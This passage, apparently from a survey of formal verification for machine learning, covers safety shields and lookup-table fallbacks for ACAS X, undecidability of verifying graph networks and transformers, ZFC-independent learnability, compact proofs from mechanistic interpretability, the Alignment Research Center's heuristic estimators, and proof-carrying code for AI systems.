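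Other researchers call such monitors shields and have weakened the assumptions that shields rely on. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates outcome probabilities from samples and protects against the worst case consistent with them. Its guarantee holds with high confidence, as a PAC bound does, but only if the environment keeps behaving as it did during sampling. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) detects violated assumptions during operation and repairs the specification, because a shield with wrong assumptions may block useful actions. *RECREG* (2026) learns to estimate which situations are dangerous when nobody knows how the environment works, but the guarantees for its deep-learning version require the learned model to be correctly calibrated.

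### A lookup table as the fallback

A fallback can also correct a network's known mistakes. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* for simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS X. They compared a network with the original lookup table at every point of the table's grid and stored the correct advice wherever the network was wrong. In flight, the system first checks these corrections for the current input and uses the network only if none matches.

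The best networks were right for at least 97% of the data, so the list of corrections was short. The combined system was almost 1,000 times smaller than the table for horizontal advice and more than 10 times smaller for vertical advice. It agrees with the table at every grid point, but real inputs usually fall between them. An earlier version by other researchers also covered inputs between grid points, but only for fixed speeds and aircraft with no vertical separation.

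### Networks that don't need a monitor

A monitor is unnecessary if the network never proposes a forbidden action. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, show how to prove this. They take a set of permitted actions that someone has already proved safe, and check that

$$\mathrm{Inv}(s)\ \Longrightarrow\ g(s)\in\mathrm{Permitted}(s)\quad\text{for every state } s.$$

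Here g is the network and Inv is the condition that permitted actions preserve, such as p ≥ v²/2b for the car. The check covers only the network's inputs and outputs, but together with the earlier proof it implies the closed loop is safe for unlimited time. Most other methods for closed loops cover only a fixed period, often just seconds.

Conditions such as p ≥ v²/2b contain squares, which most network verifiers can't handle. Teuber and colleagues approximate these conditions with linear ones, run an ordinary verifier, and then check in exact arithmetic whether each counterexample is real.

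They applied this to networks that advise pilots to climb or descend, assuming that the intruding aircraft flies level. Of the eight cases, one for each previous advisory, they proved two safe, in about 20 minutes each, and found the other six unsafe. In one example, the network advises the pilot to climb and then reverses its advice, which leads to a near mid-air collision six seconds later. The two proofs leave out "clear of conflict" advice, and both cases have counterexamples when the intruder climbs or descends. In another study, a network that steered an airship in the wind performed very well on average but was provably unsafe in large parts of its input space.

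Teuber and colleagues report that a shortage of networks that are safe for unlimited time now limits further case studies. So for small controllers with a good physical model, the lack of such networks is a bigger obstacle than the proof methods.

### What learning adds

Proving any machine safe in the physical world requires a model of that world. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) points out that traditional verification often includes one. Even without learning, the model can be wrong and the controller can be unsafe. Teuber and colleagues mention that earlier researchers proved the original ACAS X proposal unsafe. Its designers had computed its advice from a mathematical model, without a neural network.

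Some of the collisions Bak and Tran found may also have little to do with learning. In one, the system advises a turn as soon as a fast intruder comes within range, but the aircraft is too slow to get away. They suggest increasing the range. They did not test the lookup table that the networks replaced, so it is unclear how many of the collisions the table would have avoided.

Learning makes some guarantees depend on where the data came from, and proofs must be redone when the weights change. It also makes faulty sensors more harmful. Van Wesel and Goodloe note that a noisy sensor reading normally affects one output, but noise in the training data can affect every later output. Engineers often choose learning when they can't describe the environment, so their models are more likely to lack an important variable.

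With a proved monitor, the safety argument doesn't depend on the learner's choices, but the monitor still needs correct inputs. The cruise-control monitor needs the gap to the car in front. A radar can measure this, and engineers can state and test how accurate it is. If a neural network estimates the gap from camera images, the theorem guarantees safety only if the estimate is close enough in every scene the car will meet. That condition involves both the network and the outside world, and nobody has the formal description of all those scenes needed to prove it.

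## Undecidable questions about graph networks, transformers and learnability

The difficulties with learned controllers come mostly from the physical world. But no algorithm can answer certain questions for every network, even when the network, its inputs and the requirement are exactly specified. The proofs let something, usually the size of the input, grow without limit, so their practical importance depends on how closely real systems fit that assumption.

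### Graphs of any size

A graph neural network takes a graph as input, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Each node carries a list of numbers. In every layer, each node adds up its neighbours' lists and feeds the sum, along with its own list, into a small ReLU network, which produces the node's new list. A network that classifies whole graphs then adds up the lists of all nodes and passes the total through a final ReLU network.

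Sälzer and Lange (2022) proved in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* that no algorithm can decide, for every message-passing neural network N, whether there is a graph G with N(G) = 0. Their proof uses a kind of puzzle that Emil Post published in 1946, and no algorithm solves every puzzle of this kind. Each puzzle gives a few kinds of domino, with one word on top and another below. The goal is to lay some in a row, using each kind as often as needed, so that the top and the bottom spell the same text. With the dominoes aab/aa, b/abb and ba/bb, the order 1, 3, 1, 2 works, because both lines read aabbaaabb.

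A graph can represent a row of dominoes, with one node per letter and extra edges that mark where each domino begins. For each puzzle, Sälzer and Lange built a network that computes 0 at each node if the node's surroundings follow the rules and a positive number otherwise. The network outputs the sum of these values, so it outputs 0 for some graph exactly when the puzzle has a solution. It needs only one layer before the final sum.

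The same paper proves that a different question is decidable, in which the network classifies one node instead of the whole graph and no node has more than d neighbours. The graph can still be any size, but information travels at most k steps in a network with k layers. With three layers and at most 10 neighbours per node, the answer depends on a tree of at most 1 + 10 + 90 + 810 = 911 nodes. There are finitely many such trees, and for each one the computation is an ordinary ReLU network, which a verifier such as Reluplex can check. So having infinitely many possible inputs doesn't by itself make a question undecidable. But this question becomes undecidable if the input may contain a node connected to all the others, because that node can receive information about every mistake in the graph.

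The undecidability proof also needs exact arithmetic. Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable*, studied networks that store every number in a fixed number of bits. A sum that grows too large stays at the largest number available, so the network can't count beyond a limit. Verification is then decidable for graphs of any size. For example, one could check whether a network classifies every power plant with over a thousand users as essential. In their experiments, storing the weights in 8 bits generally changed accuracy by no more than 1%. But the verification problem is complete for NEXPTIME or its complement, depending on the question, so it provably has no polynomial-time algorithm. For NP-complete problems, such as verifying ReLU networks, the lack of such an algorithm is only conjectured. Limiting the number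 of nodes makes the search for a counterexample NP-complete.

*Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations* (2024) instead obtains decidability by restricting the nonlinear step to bounded functions, such as a ReLU capped at a maximum value.

### Texts of any length

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, reads a sequence of symbols. In its attention layers, each position takes a weighted average of information from other positions. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies the problem of deciding whether a given transformer accepts any text. Many verification questions have this form. For example, to verify that a transformer accepts only messages in which a permitted value follows every key, one checks whether it accepts any message that breaks this rule.

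They proved the question undecidable for transformers that attend only to the highest-scoring positions and receive each symbol's exact position. The proof uses a tiling puzzle with rows of 1, 2, 3 and more tiles, in which neighbouring tiles must match. A text lists the tiles row by row, and the attention layers find each tile's neighbours to the right and in the next row. Each row can record a computer's memory at one moment, so a correct tiling can describe a complete run of a program. The number of bits used to represent the transformer's numbers has to grow with the logarithm of the text's length.

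This left open whether the result holds for softmax attention, which practical transformers use and which gives every position some weight. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, showed that it does, even for transformers with two attention layers and no information about the order of the symbols. Such a transformer can only count symbols, but it can multiply the counts. Take the text aaabb with an end marker, which makes six symbols. An attention layer that weights all positions equally computes the share of a's, 3/6 = ½. A ReLU then keeps this ½ at the positions that hold a b and replaces it with 0 elsewhere. Averaging again gives

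$$\frac{2\times\frac12}{6}=\frac16=\frac{3\times2}{6^2},$$

which is the product of the two counts divided by the square of the length.

The transformer can therefore check whether the counts solve an equation such as x² = 2y² + 1. The string aaabb gives a solution, with x = 3 and y = 2. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers, which settled Hilbert's tenth problem. Any such equation can be rewritten as a system of quadratic equations, so two layers are enough. The undecidability result is false for one layer.

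Theoretical transformers often differ from real ones. For instance, *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) multiplies the attention scores by the logarithm of the input's length, because softmax otherwise can't concentrate on a few positions in a very long input. The counting construction weights all positions equally, so it doesn't need this scaling, but its averages must stay accurate however long the input is.

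With a fixed number of bits, the question becomes decidable. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show that, if positional information repeats periodically, a long enough text contains parts that can be removed without changing the transformer's answer. A transformer that accepts at least one text therefore accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the transformer's size. For a different type of attention, which always selects a single position, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) found in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* that the shortest accepted text can be doubly exponentially long. Their transformers grow only polynomially in N but can count to 2 to the power 2ᴺ, which is about 10³⁰⁸ for N = 10. Such a transformer could reject every text short enough to test and still accept a longer one.

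### When no amount of data is known to be enough

Undecidability also affects learning. Suppose a learner wants to find a rule that is correct for texts of every length, and knows that a two-layer transformer of at most a certain size can express it. The learner sees the right answer for every text of up to L symbols. How large must L be before only one such rule fits?

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proved that no algorithm can compute a sufficient L from the size. Such an algorithm could be used to decide whether a transformer accepts any text, by running the transformer on all texts of up to L symbols. If it accepted none of them, it would match a transformer that rejects everything, and so would have to reject all longer texts too. But the paper shows, by another encoding of polynomial equations, that no algorithm can decide whether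 a transformer accepts any text. The required length therefore grows faster than any computable function.

The theorem assumes that the transformer doesn't round inside its attention layers. If it does round there, checking texts of up to exponential length is enough, and sometimes necessary. For example, a one-layer transformer with p-bit numbers can accept exactly the texts that contain at least 2ᵖ a's. For p = 16, it rejects every text with fewer than 65,536 symbols, so on those texts it behaves like a transformer that rejects everything.

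Both results are about learning a rule perfectly. A PAC bound allows a small share of errors on texts from one distribution, and MLCert's counting argument works for a transformer with a fixed number of bits, however long the texts are. Such a bound can't guarantee good performance on texts longer than the distribution usually produces.

### A learning problem that the axioms don't settle

In *Learnability can be undecidable*, Ben-David, Hrubeš, Moran and colleagues (2019) found a different kind of limit. They use "undecidable" for a statement that the standard axioms of mathematics (ZFC) neither prove nor refute. Taylor (2019), in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, calls a single statement of this kind "independent" and keeps "undecidable" for a problem whose infinitely many instances no single algorithm can decide.

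Their learning problem starts from an unknown distribution P over finitely many numbers between 0 and 1. The learner sees m independent draws from P and must name a finite set with probability at least ⅔ under P. It must succeed with probability at least ⅔, and m can't depend on P. Returning the sample isn't enough, because P might be spread evenly over a million times m numbers. If ZFC is consistent, it neither proves nor refutes that a successful learner exists.

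The proof restates learning as a compression problem. A sender gets a finite set of numbers and passes some of them to a receiver, who must name a finite set that contains all the originals. With whole numbers, the sender only needs to pass the largest. If it has 3 and 7, it sends 7, and the receiver names every whole number from 0 to 7. This method fails for real numbers in their usual order, because infinitely many of them lie between 0 and any positive number.

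Whether another order works depends on how many real numbers there are. The whole numbers have the smallest infinite size, ℵ₀, and the next sizes are ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and so on. The real numbers, or the continuum, are more numerous than the whole numbers, and the continuum hypothesis is the claim that their size is ℵ₁. If it is true, the real numbers can be ordered so that those before any given number x can be listed as number 0, number 1 and so on. Given three numbers, the sender passes on the last one in this order, x, and whichever of the other two is later in the list for x, say number 57. The receiver names x and numbers 0 to 57 on that list, which must include the missing one.

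In general, a sender can leave out one of k + 2 numbers exactly when the size of the continuum is at most ℵₖ. If the continuum is larger than every ℵₖ, the sender can never leave anything out.

A learner that succeeds with d examples gives a way to compress. Take m + 1 points, where m is at least 1.5d, and let P be uniform on them. If no point were recoverable from the others, then whenever the learner saw d of the points, it would output a set containing none of the rest. That set would have probability at most d/(m + 1), which is less than ⅔, so the learner would fail. Conversely, a way to compress gives a learner. Repeated compression reduces a large sample to a few points, from which the receiver recovers a finite set containing the whole sample. A set that depends on so few points and still contains a large sample probably covers most of P.

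Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that ZFC neither refutes nor proves the continuum hypothesis. ZFC also permits the continuum to be larger than every ℵₖ, so it can't settle whether the learner exists.

The result relies on counting any mathematical function as a learner, including functions that no computer could run. Ben-David and colleagues identify this as the source of the problem. *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis* (Hart, 2019) shows that no successful learner meets a mild regularity condition, Borel measurability, and proposes retitling Ben-David and colleagues' paper "EMX-learning is impossible" (EMX is their name for the learning problem). The method for whole numbers still works for fractions, and if the numbers are 32-bit, the learner can name all of them.

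The result did end the search for a general criterion of learnability. For ordinary classification from labelled examples, a class of rules is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way, and it is 1 for the thresholds in the blood-test example. An early version of the work, *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms* (Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues, 2017), had already concluded that no similar quantity determines learnability for the new problem.

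Independence from ZFC can also disappear when the learner may make random choices. Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026), in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, consider an infinite set A and markers b₁, b₂ and so on. The unknown target is either a single point or A plus one marker. The learner sees only examples from the target and has to return a set of one of these two kinds. If it has seen several points of A but no marker, any marker it includes may be wrong. Choosing the marker at random from the first 100 keeps the expected error from a wrong marker to at most 1%. Without random choices, the learner has to vary the marker with the sample. ZFC doesn't settle whether this can work when A has size ℵ_ω, the first size above every ℵₖ with k finite. It does work when A is smaller, including when A is countable.

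### Rice's theorem and chosen instances

Rice's theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every ordinary program, whether it has a given property of what programs compute, if some programs have that property and others lack it. For example, if a tool could decide whether a program ever outputs 5, we could use it to decide whether any program Q halts. We would give the tool a program that runs Q, discards its output and then outputs 5.

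Transformers that read a text once are easier to analyse because they always finish after a known number of steps, so any question about a single text is decidable. Questions about all texts can be undecidable, because a text can contain a tiling or the solution to an equation, which the transformer only has to check. If a transformer accepts some text, running it on that text proves this, so only the claim that it accepts no text can lack a proof.

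Even in an undecidable class, many members are easy. Consider a two-layer transformer that uses the multiplication described above and accepts a text if the share of a's times the share of b's is greater than ¼. The shares p and q add up to at most 1, so

$$pq\ \le\ p(1-p)\ \le\ \tfrac14,$$

and the transformer accepts no text of any length. As Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange point out, their theorem rules out only methods that are fully automatic, never wrong and always able to confirm a true property. Proofs about chosen transformers are still possible.

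This reply works best when engineers can choose a system that is easy to prove things about, as the seL4 team did. A transformer is trained for performance, and there may be no known formula as simple as pq for what it computes. Without such a formula, a proof is hard to find, but this difficulty doesn't come from undecidability.

However, undecidability does imply that for some individual members the property is true but has no proof. If ZFC could prove that a transformer accepts nothing whenever this is true, an algorithm could alternate between trying texts and checking possible proofs until it found either an accepted text or a proof. It would decide the question for every transformer, which is impossible if ZFC proves only true statements of this kind. For example, some polynomial equation has a solution exactly if ZFC contains a contradiction, and a two-layer transformer can check its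 solutions. If ZFC is consistent, the transformer accepts nothing, but ZFC can't prove this, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Stronger axioms could prove it, but they would have an unprovable example of their own. This is the serious kind of failure, but the example was designed to have it, so it gives little reason to expect the same of a property that someone needs from a trained network.

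### Finite, but too many to list

A deployed transformer has a fixed number of bits and a maximum input length, so trying every input would settle any question about its outputs, as with the ACAS Xu networks. The complete list of results would be a proof, so the answer can't be independent of the axioms.

This is of little practical help, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 symbols there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 symbols, far too many to try. The same problem arises with ordinary programs. A computer with 8 gigabytes of memory has about 2 to the power 64 billion states, so in principle one can decide whether any program on it halts by running it until it halts or repeats a state, but nobody verifies software this way because there are too many states.

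A length limit does help in another way, by excluding the enormous texts on which the hardest examples depend. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show that deciding whether a transformer accepts some text of at most n symbols is NP-complete, if one measures the running time against n itself. Verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete, and tools often succeed at it even though the worst case is hard.

The limit on text length can also distract from a simpler proof. The argument that pq is at most ¼ takes one line and covers all 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ texts as well as every longer one. Checking the texts one by one would be infeasible, and such a proof would have to be redone if the maximum length doubled. In exact arithmetic, it is easier here to prove the bound for texts of every length than to check the finite set. With rounding, the proof also needs a bound on the error, since a product very close to ¼ might round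 up.

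## A small transformer that finds the largest number: how long a proof must be

The proof that pq is at most ¼ is short because we know what that transformer computes. Nobody chooses a trained transformer's weights by hand, so someone first has to work out what it computes, a task called mechanistic interpretability. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) measures how much this work shortens proofs about networks small enough to check completely.

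The experiment used 151 transformers, each trained to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has one attention layer and 8,320 weights. The goal was to prove a lower bound on each network's accuracy over all possible inputs.

They tried 102 proof strategies. Each consists of a program C that reads the weights and returns a number, and a theorem that, for every network M of this type,

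$$C(M)\ \le\ \mathrm{accuracy}(M).$$

A record of C running on a particular network completes the proof. The theorem is short, so the length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations C performs.

### From every sequence to a few cases

The simplest program runs the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 sequences. This takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations and gives the exact accuracy, which averages 99.92%.

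Shorter proofs use the fact that all 151 networks work in much the same way. The attention layer gives each number a weight that grows by a factor of about 3.4 whenever the number increases by 1. It then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights, and their order hardly matters. For the sequence 20, 37, 31, 40, 40 gets about 98% of the weight and 37 gets most of the rest.

Suppose a sequence contains its largest number m, a last number q (which matters separately because the network gives its answer at that position) and two smaller numbers a and b. For any wrong answer, let S(a, b) be its score minus the right answer's score, multiplied by the total attention weight before rescaling. If we ignore the effect of order, S is a sum with one term for each number in the sequence, so

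$$S(a,b)=\tfrac12\big[S(a,a)+S(b,b)\big].$$

The network is right if S is negative for every wrong answer. So if it is right when a replaces b and when b replaces a, it is also right on the original sequence. The program therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers, which reduces the 16.8 million sequences to about 179,000 cases. Because order can matter, the program assumes the worst order in each case.

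This proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, 4 million times fewer than running every sequence, and guarantees 95.3% accuracy on average. The bound is lower than the true accuracy because the worst-order assumption makes the program reject some sequences that the network gets right.

The shorter proof saves much more computation on longer sequences. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, running every sequence would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The shorter proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy.

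### Worst cases that cannot happen together

To shorten the proof further, the program has to avoid considering three numbers at once. It can find the worst value of each part of the calculation separately and add them, but those worst values may not be able to occur together. Suppose two parts of a score are 10 and −9 when the largest number is 30, and 0 and 1 when it is 50. Their sum is 1 in both cases, but adding the separate minimums gives 0 + (−9) = −9. One remedy is to average the second part over everything except the largest number, and add this average to the first part before taking any minimum. This doubled the guaranteed accuracy with a proof of about the same length.

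The program also treats all numbers well below the largest alike. It counts a sequence as wrong if another number is too close to the largest, which applied to about 6.9% of sequences for the network the team studied most closely.

Another shortcut uses a pattern in the table of attention scores, which has a row for each possible last number and a column for each number it can attend to. This simple pattern, in which the score rises with the size of the number attended to, accounts for nearly all of the table. The program can compute the pattern and bound the rest.

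| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Take worst cases separately, with averaging | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same without averaging | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| With averaging and an approximate attention table | 2²² | 67.5% |
| The same with a cheaper bound on the approximation error | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

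The last two strategies save little or no computation at this size, but some of the computation they require grows more slowly as the vocabulary and the network grow.

An ordinary test would guarantee a higher accuracy than any of these shortcuts. With 10,000 random sequences, the margin would be 1.5 points, as for CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, so a network that got 99.9% of them right would have a guarantee of about 98.4%. But the proofs can't fail because of an unlucky sample. They also bound accuracy separately for different groups of sequences, so one can recompute the overall bound if some groups become more common.

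These proofs fall short of formal verification. The general theorems are proved on paper, with some proofs only sketched, and the programs use floating-point arithmetic without bounding the rounding error.

### Noise that a proof has to add up

The attention table is a product of four matrices. After the program removes the main patterns from each, the rest looks like noise. In the most closely studied network, this noise changes the difference between two scores in the same row by at most 1.85. Increasing a number by 1 raises its score by about 7, so the noise has little effect.

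However, finding the 1.85 requires multiplying out the matrices, which the shorter proof is supposed to avoid. The program can instead multiply together the largest factor by which each matrix can stretch a vector, which gives a bound of 43. Two methods that need less computation give 97 and 2,732. With a bound of 43, the proof has to allow for noise that makes a number look about 6 larger than it is. With 2,732, this rises to about 390, which is useless when the numbers only go up to 63.

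The bounds are so loose because they assume that the noise in each matrix combines in the worst possible way with the noise in the next. The bounds get looser with depth. If each layer could at most double an error, a bound for ten layers would have to allow for an error 1,024 times as large, even if real errors hardly grow. Gross and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to short proofs about larger networks.

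### Larger networks

A person had to find the mechanism and design the proofs for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the activity in all layers of the first using a single list of features. The method bounds the error of this description layer by layer, as Murray does for rounding error, but a crosscoder's errors, unlike rounding errors, don't start out tiny.

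For a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the method gave useful bounds for some individual layers but a vacuous one for the whole model. Part of the error arises when several features affect the same neuron. Keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 10% of the performance that the full description recovered, and training the crosscoder to avoid this overlap raised that to 63%.

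*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives a method for pretrained transformers that covers only a limited range of changes to one input. If researchers have seen an attention head do a particular job on that input, the method can prove that the head does the same job on every input in the range. Like a proof of local robustness, this leaves most inputs uncovered.

Full explanations are hard to find even for tiny networks. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that also funded the study by Gross and colleagues, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The largest one its researchers more or less fully understood at the time had 32 parameters. The transformers that find the largest number are bigger, but the proofs about them needed only a partial explanation.

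### Can a network be right for no short reason?

Complexity theorists expect that some networks have true properties with no short proof, as the ACAS Xu section explained. But the networks in those arguments encode logical puzzles, and trained networks may be different. A network with 8,320 weights that is right on nearly 16.8 million sequences can't have memorised them one by one, so it must use some regularity. That doesn't guarantee a short proof, because the proof must also show that the noise does no harm. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation, at least for humans, of why errors don't build up from layer to layer.

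The Alignment Research Center's researchers are more optimistic. They believe that whenever a system's behavior would be an extraordinary coincidence if it arose by chance, there is a structural reason for it. They call this the no-coincidence principle. Their *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 1 for 49% of inputs, when a simple estimate predicts 50%. With 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, that gap is far too large to be chance. One possible reason is that different parts of the circuit use the same inputs and are therefore correlated. Another is that only ten of the bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. In that case the 49% has no deeper reason, but it can still be explained briefly by showing that the other 90 bits don't matter and checking the 1,024 cases.

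The principle is a conjecture, and even if it is true, the explanation may be impossible to find from the finished weights. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* points out that most cryptographers believe one can scramble a program so that anyone with realistic computing power learns nothing more from its code than from running it. The original program and a record of the scrambling would explain the scrambled version, but nobody could recover either from the scrambled code. The center therefore plans to monitor training and record each structure as it forms.

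### Estimates instead of proofs

The center also proposes to replace proofs with estimates. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) defines a heuristic estimator as an algorithm that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. New arguments can change the guess. The estimator might treat two events as independent unless it is given an argument that they aren't.

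Suppose a disaster happens only if three conditions hold at once, each with probability one in a million. Treating them as independent gives an estimate of 10⁻¹⁸. If someone then shows that the second condition holds whenever the first does, the estimate rises to 10⁻¹². Without knowing how the conditions are related, we can prove only that the probability is at most 10⁻⁶. The original estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ may be much closer to the truth than this bound, but it could also be too low by a factor of up to a trillion.

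The noise in the attention table shows the same trade-off on a real network. When Gross and colleagues replaced the entries of the four noise matrices with random numbers of similar size, the largest difference was about 1.31. This is much closer to the true value of 1.85 than the bounds of 43 and above, but it is too low, so a proof that used it as an upper bound would be invalid. The real noise evidently has some structure that the random numbers lack.

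A good heuristic estimator has been hard to define. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) argues that it should not be able to predict its own errors, but also finds barriers to building an accurate estimator with this property for two problems. The center now has a more concrete goal, the matching sampling principle. This conjecture states that every type of network has an estimator that is at least as accurate as random sampling with the same computing time, provided the estimator is given a suitable explanation about as long as the network's weights.

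The estimator must also be "mechanistic". The center has no formal definition of the term, but it roughly means that estimates never rely on the assumption that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose the only available argument gives an estimate of 0 for a network's average output, and the network outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. Sampling would give an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, where 2ⁿ is the number of possible inputs, until it was supplied with an explanation of why the other outputs should also be 1. The requirement is meant for networks that behave well in every test but might, very rarely, do something catastrophic.

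### Results for random networks

The main result so far is for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that estimates a network's average output without running any inputs through it. For a single ReLU whose input is a standard normal number, the average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, whereas an average over 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006. In a wide network, each neuron sums many inputs, so its total is close to normally distributed. The algorithm calculates the means and correlations in each layer from those in the layer before, and can correct for the ways the distribution isn't normal.

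For networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method works especially well for rare events. With about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 to within 30%. That many samples would almost always include no such event.

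Wu and colleagues proved on paper that, for a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, their method's advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the network's width when high accuracy is required. The guarantee covers the average error over random weights, so it doesn't apply to trained networks, whose weights are far from random. When they used the estimates to train a small network to imitate another, ordinary training was slightly more efficient. The Alignment Research Center has since launched a public contest to improve the algorithms, also for random networks. Handling trained networks requires a way to turn the structure that training creates into an explanation the estimator can use, and the center's researchers acknowledge in their overview that they don't fully understand a single non-trivial example of this.

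Even if the programme succeeds, its estimates will lack some advantages of a proof. A small average error allows large errors on a few networks, so someone who chooses the weights could pick ones for which the estimate is badly wrong. The estimator also isn't required to check the explanation it receives. Suppose training tries many random settings of the weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. A program that recorded the training can report this, but the Alignment Research Center acknowledges that the program can't give a short argument that the estimator could verify. The estimator has to use the report without verifying it, whereas a proof assistant checks every step of a proof.

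## The argument that the obstacles are engineering

The Alignment Research Center is looking for a substitute for proof. An older and more confident view is that ordinary proofs will do, and that only the amount of work has held them back. The argument runs as follows:

1. A learning algorithm is a finite program, and a trained model is a finite list of numbers with exact rules for using them. Both have precise definitions, so people can state theorems about them.
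2. Proof assistants can express the mathematics these theorems need, including probability for continuous quantities.
3. The claims that people make for learners, such as PAC bounds, are theorems, and many already have proofs on paper.
4. What remains is therefore to build libraries, automate the routine steps and do the labour.

Much of this argument has held up. Rounding complicates the definition of a trained model, but the definition is still precise if it specifies the order of operations. Certigrad, SampCert and the proof about decision stumps sometimes had to add missing mathematics, but Lean could express what they needed.

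The argument assumes that claims about learners are theorems, so it works only for claims that are formally stated, true, and have proofs of manageable length. A PAC bound is a theorem, but "this network recognises pedestrians" is not, because nobody has a mathematical definition of an image of a pedestrian. No amount of labour will prove a false claim, and a true claim may have no proof short enough to carry out.

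### From a comment thread to a research programme

An early version of this argument appeared in 2015, the year of Aiken's proposal, in the comments on a blog post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studied how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. MIRI argued in the post that testing alone would not give enough confidence in such a system. One commenter objected that machine learning, like computer graphics, is all approximation, that its best methods are too complex to analyse formally, and that its safety has to be shown by experiment. Another replied that verifying learning systems "up to epsilon-delta bounds", meaning PAC bounds, "should be quite doable", because PAC learning is already the foundation of the field.

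The reply is right that approximation doesn't prevent proof, because a theorem can state exactly how large an error may be. But a further comment pointed out that PAC theory covers only learning from labelled examples, ignores how learning unfolds over time, and implies that even finite automata are not learnable. A finite automaton reads symbols one at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. One with two states can check whether a message contains an even number of 1s.

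"Not learnable" here means that no fast algorithm finds a good automaton in every case, assuming that certain codes are hard to break. A guarantee for a particular automaton is still possible. There are at most 100²⁰⁰ × 2¹⁰⁰ automata with 100 states that read 0s and 1s, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 990. About 50,000 examples are then enough, by the formula that MLCert uses for neural networks, to ensure with 95% confidence that no such automaton's training accuracy exceeds its true accuracy by more than 10 points. If a search happens to find an automaton that fits the data well, the bound applies to it.

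The answer in the thread was that bounds for more complicated learners were an open problem, but that someone should prove "a limitary theorem" before calling such bounds impossible. Researchers have since proved several theorems about limits, but the undecidability results for graph networks and transformers don't settle whether such bounds are possible for deployed systems.

Tristan and colleagues (2020) automated part of the problem with a translator that writes measurability proofs. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes the most ambitious version of the argument. It starts from the facts that even a superintelligent system cannot prove a false theorem and that a cheap, simple machine can check a proof.

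Tegmark and Omohundro's main tool is proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in the 1990s. Whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it meets a given specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Nobody has to trust the supplier, which could be an AI system with unknown aims. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend this to physical equipment, with graphics processors that run only certified programs and DNA synthesis machines that require a proof of safety.

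Producing a formally verified program takes four steps: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the specification, with help from AI. In 2023 they saw the code and the proof as the two hard steps and expected AI to take over both soon.

They also expect that powerful deployed systems will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models seem "far too messy" to verify. Neural networks would help discover algorithms and proofs. AI systems would then write ordinary code, or researchers would extract the algorithm a trained network has learned and turn it into code. This plan would give up on verifying much of what people hoped to verify, and nobody has solved the problem of extracting algorithms from networks beyond small examples.

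### Thirty thousand lines in five hundred hours

The prediction about labour is easier to test. For AI4SLT, Zhang and colleagues formalised a large part of statistical learning theory in Lean. The project took about 500 hours of supervised work and produced about 30,000 lines of code. People planned the proofs, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote most of them.

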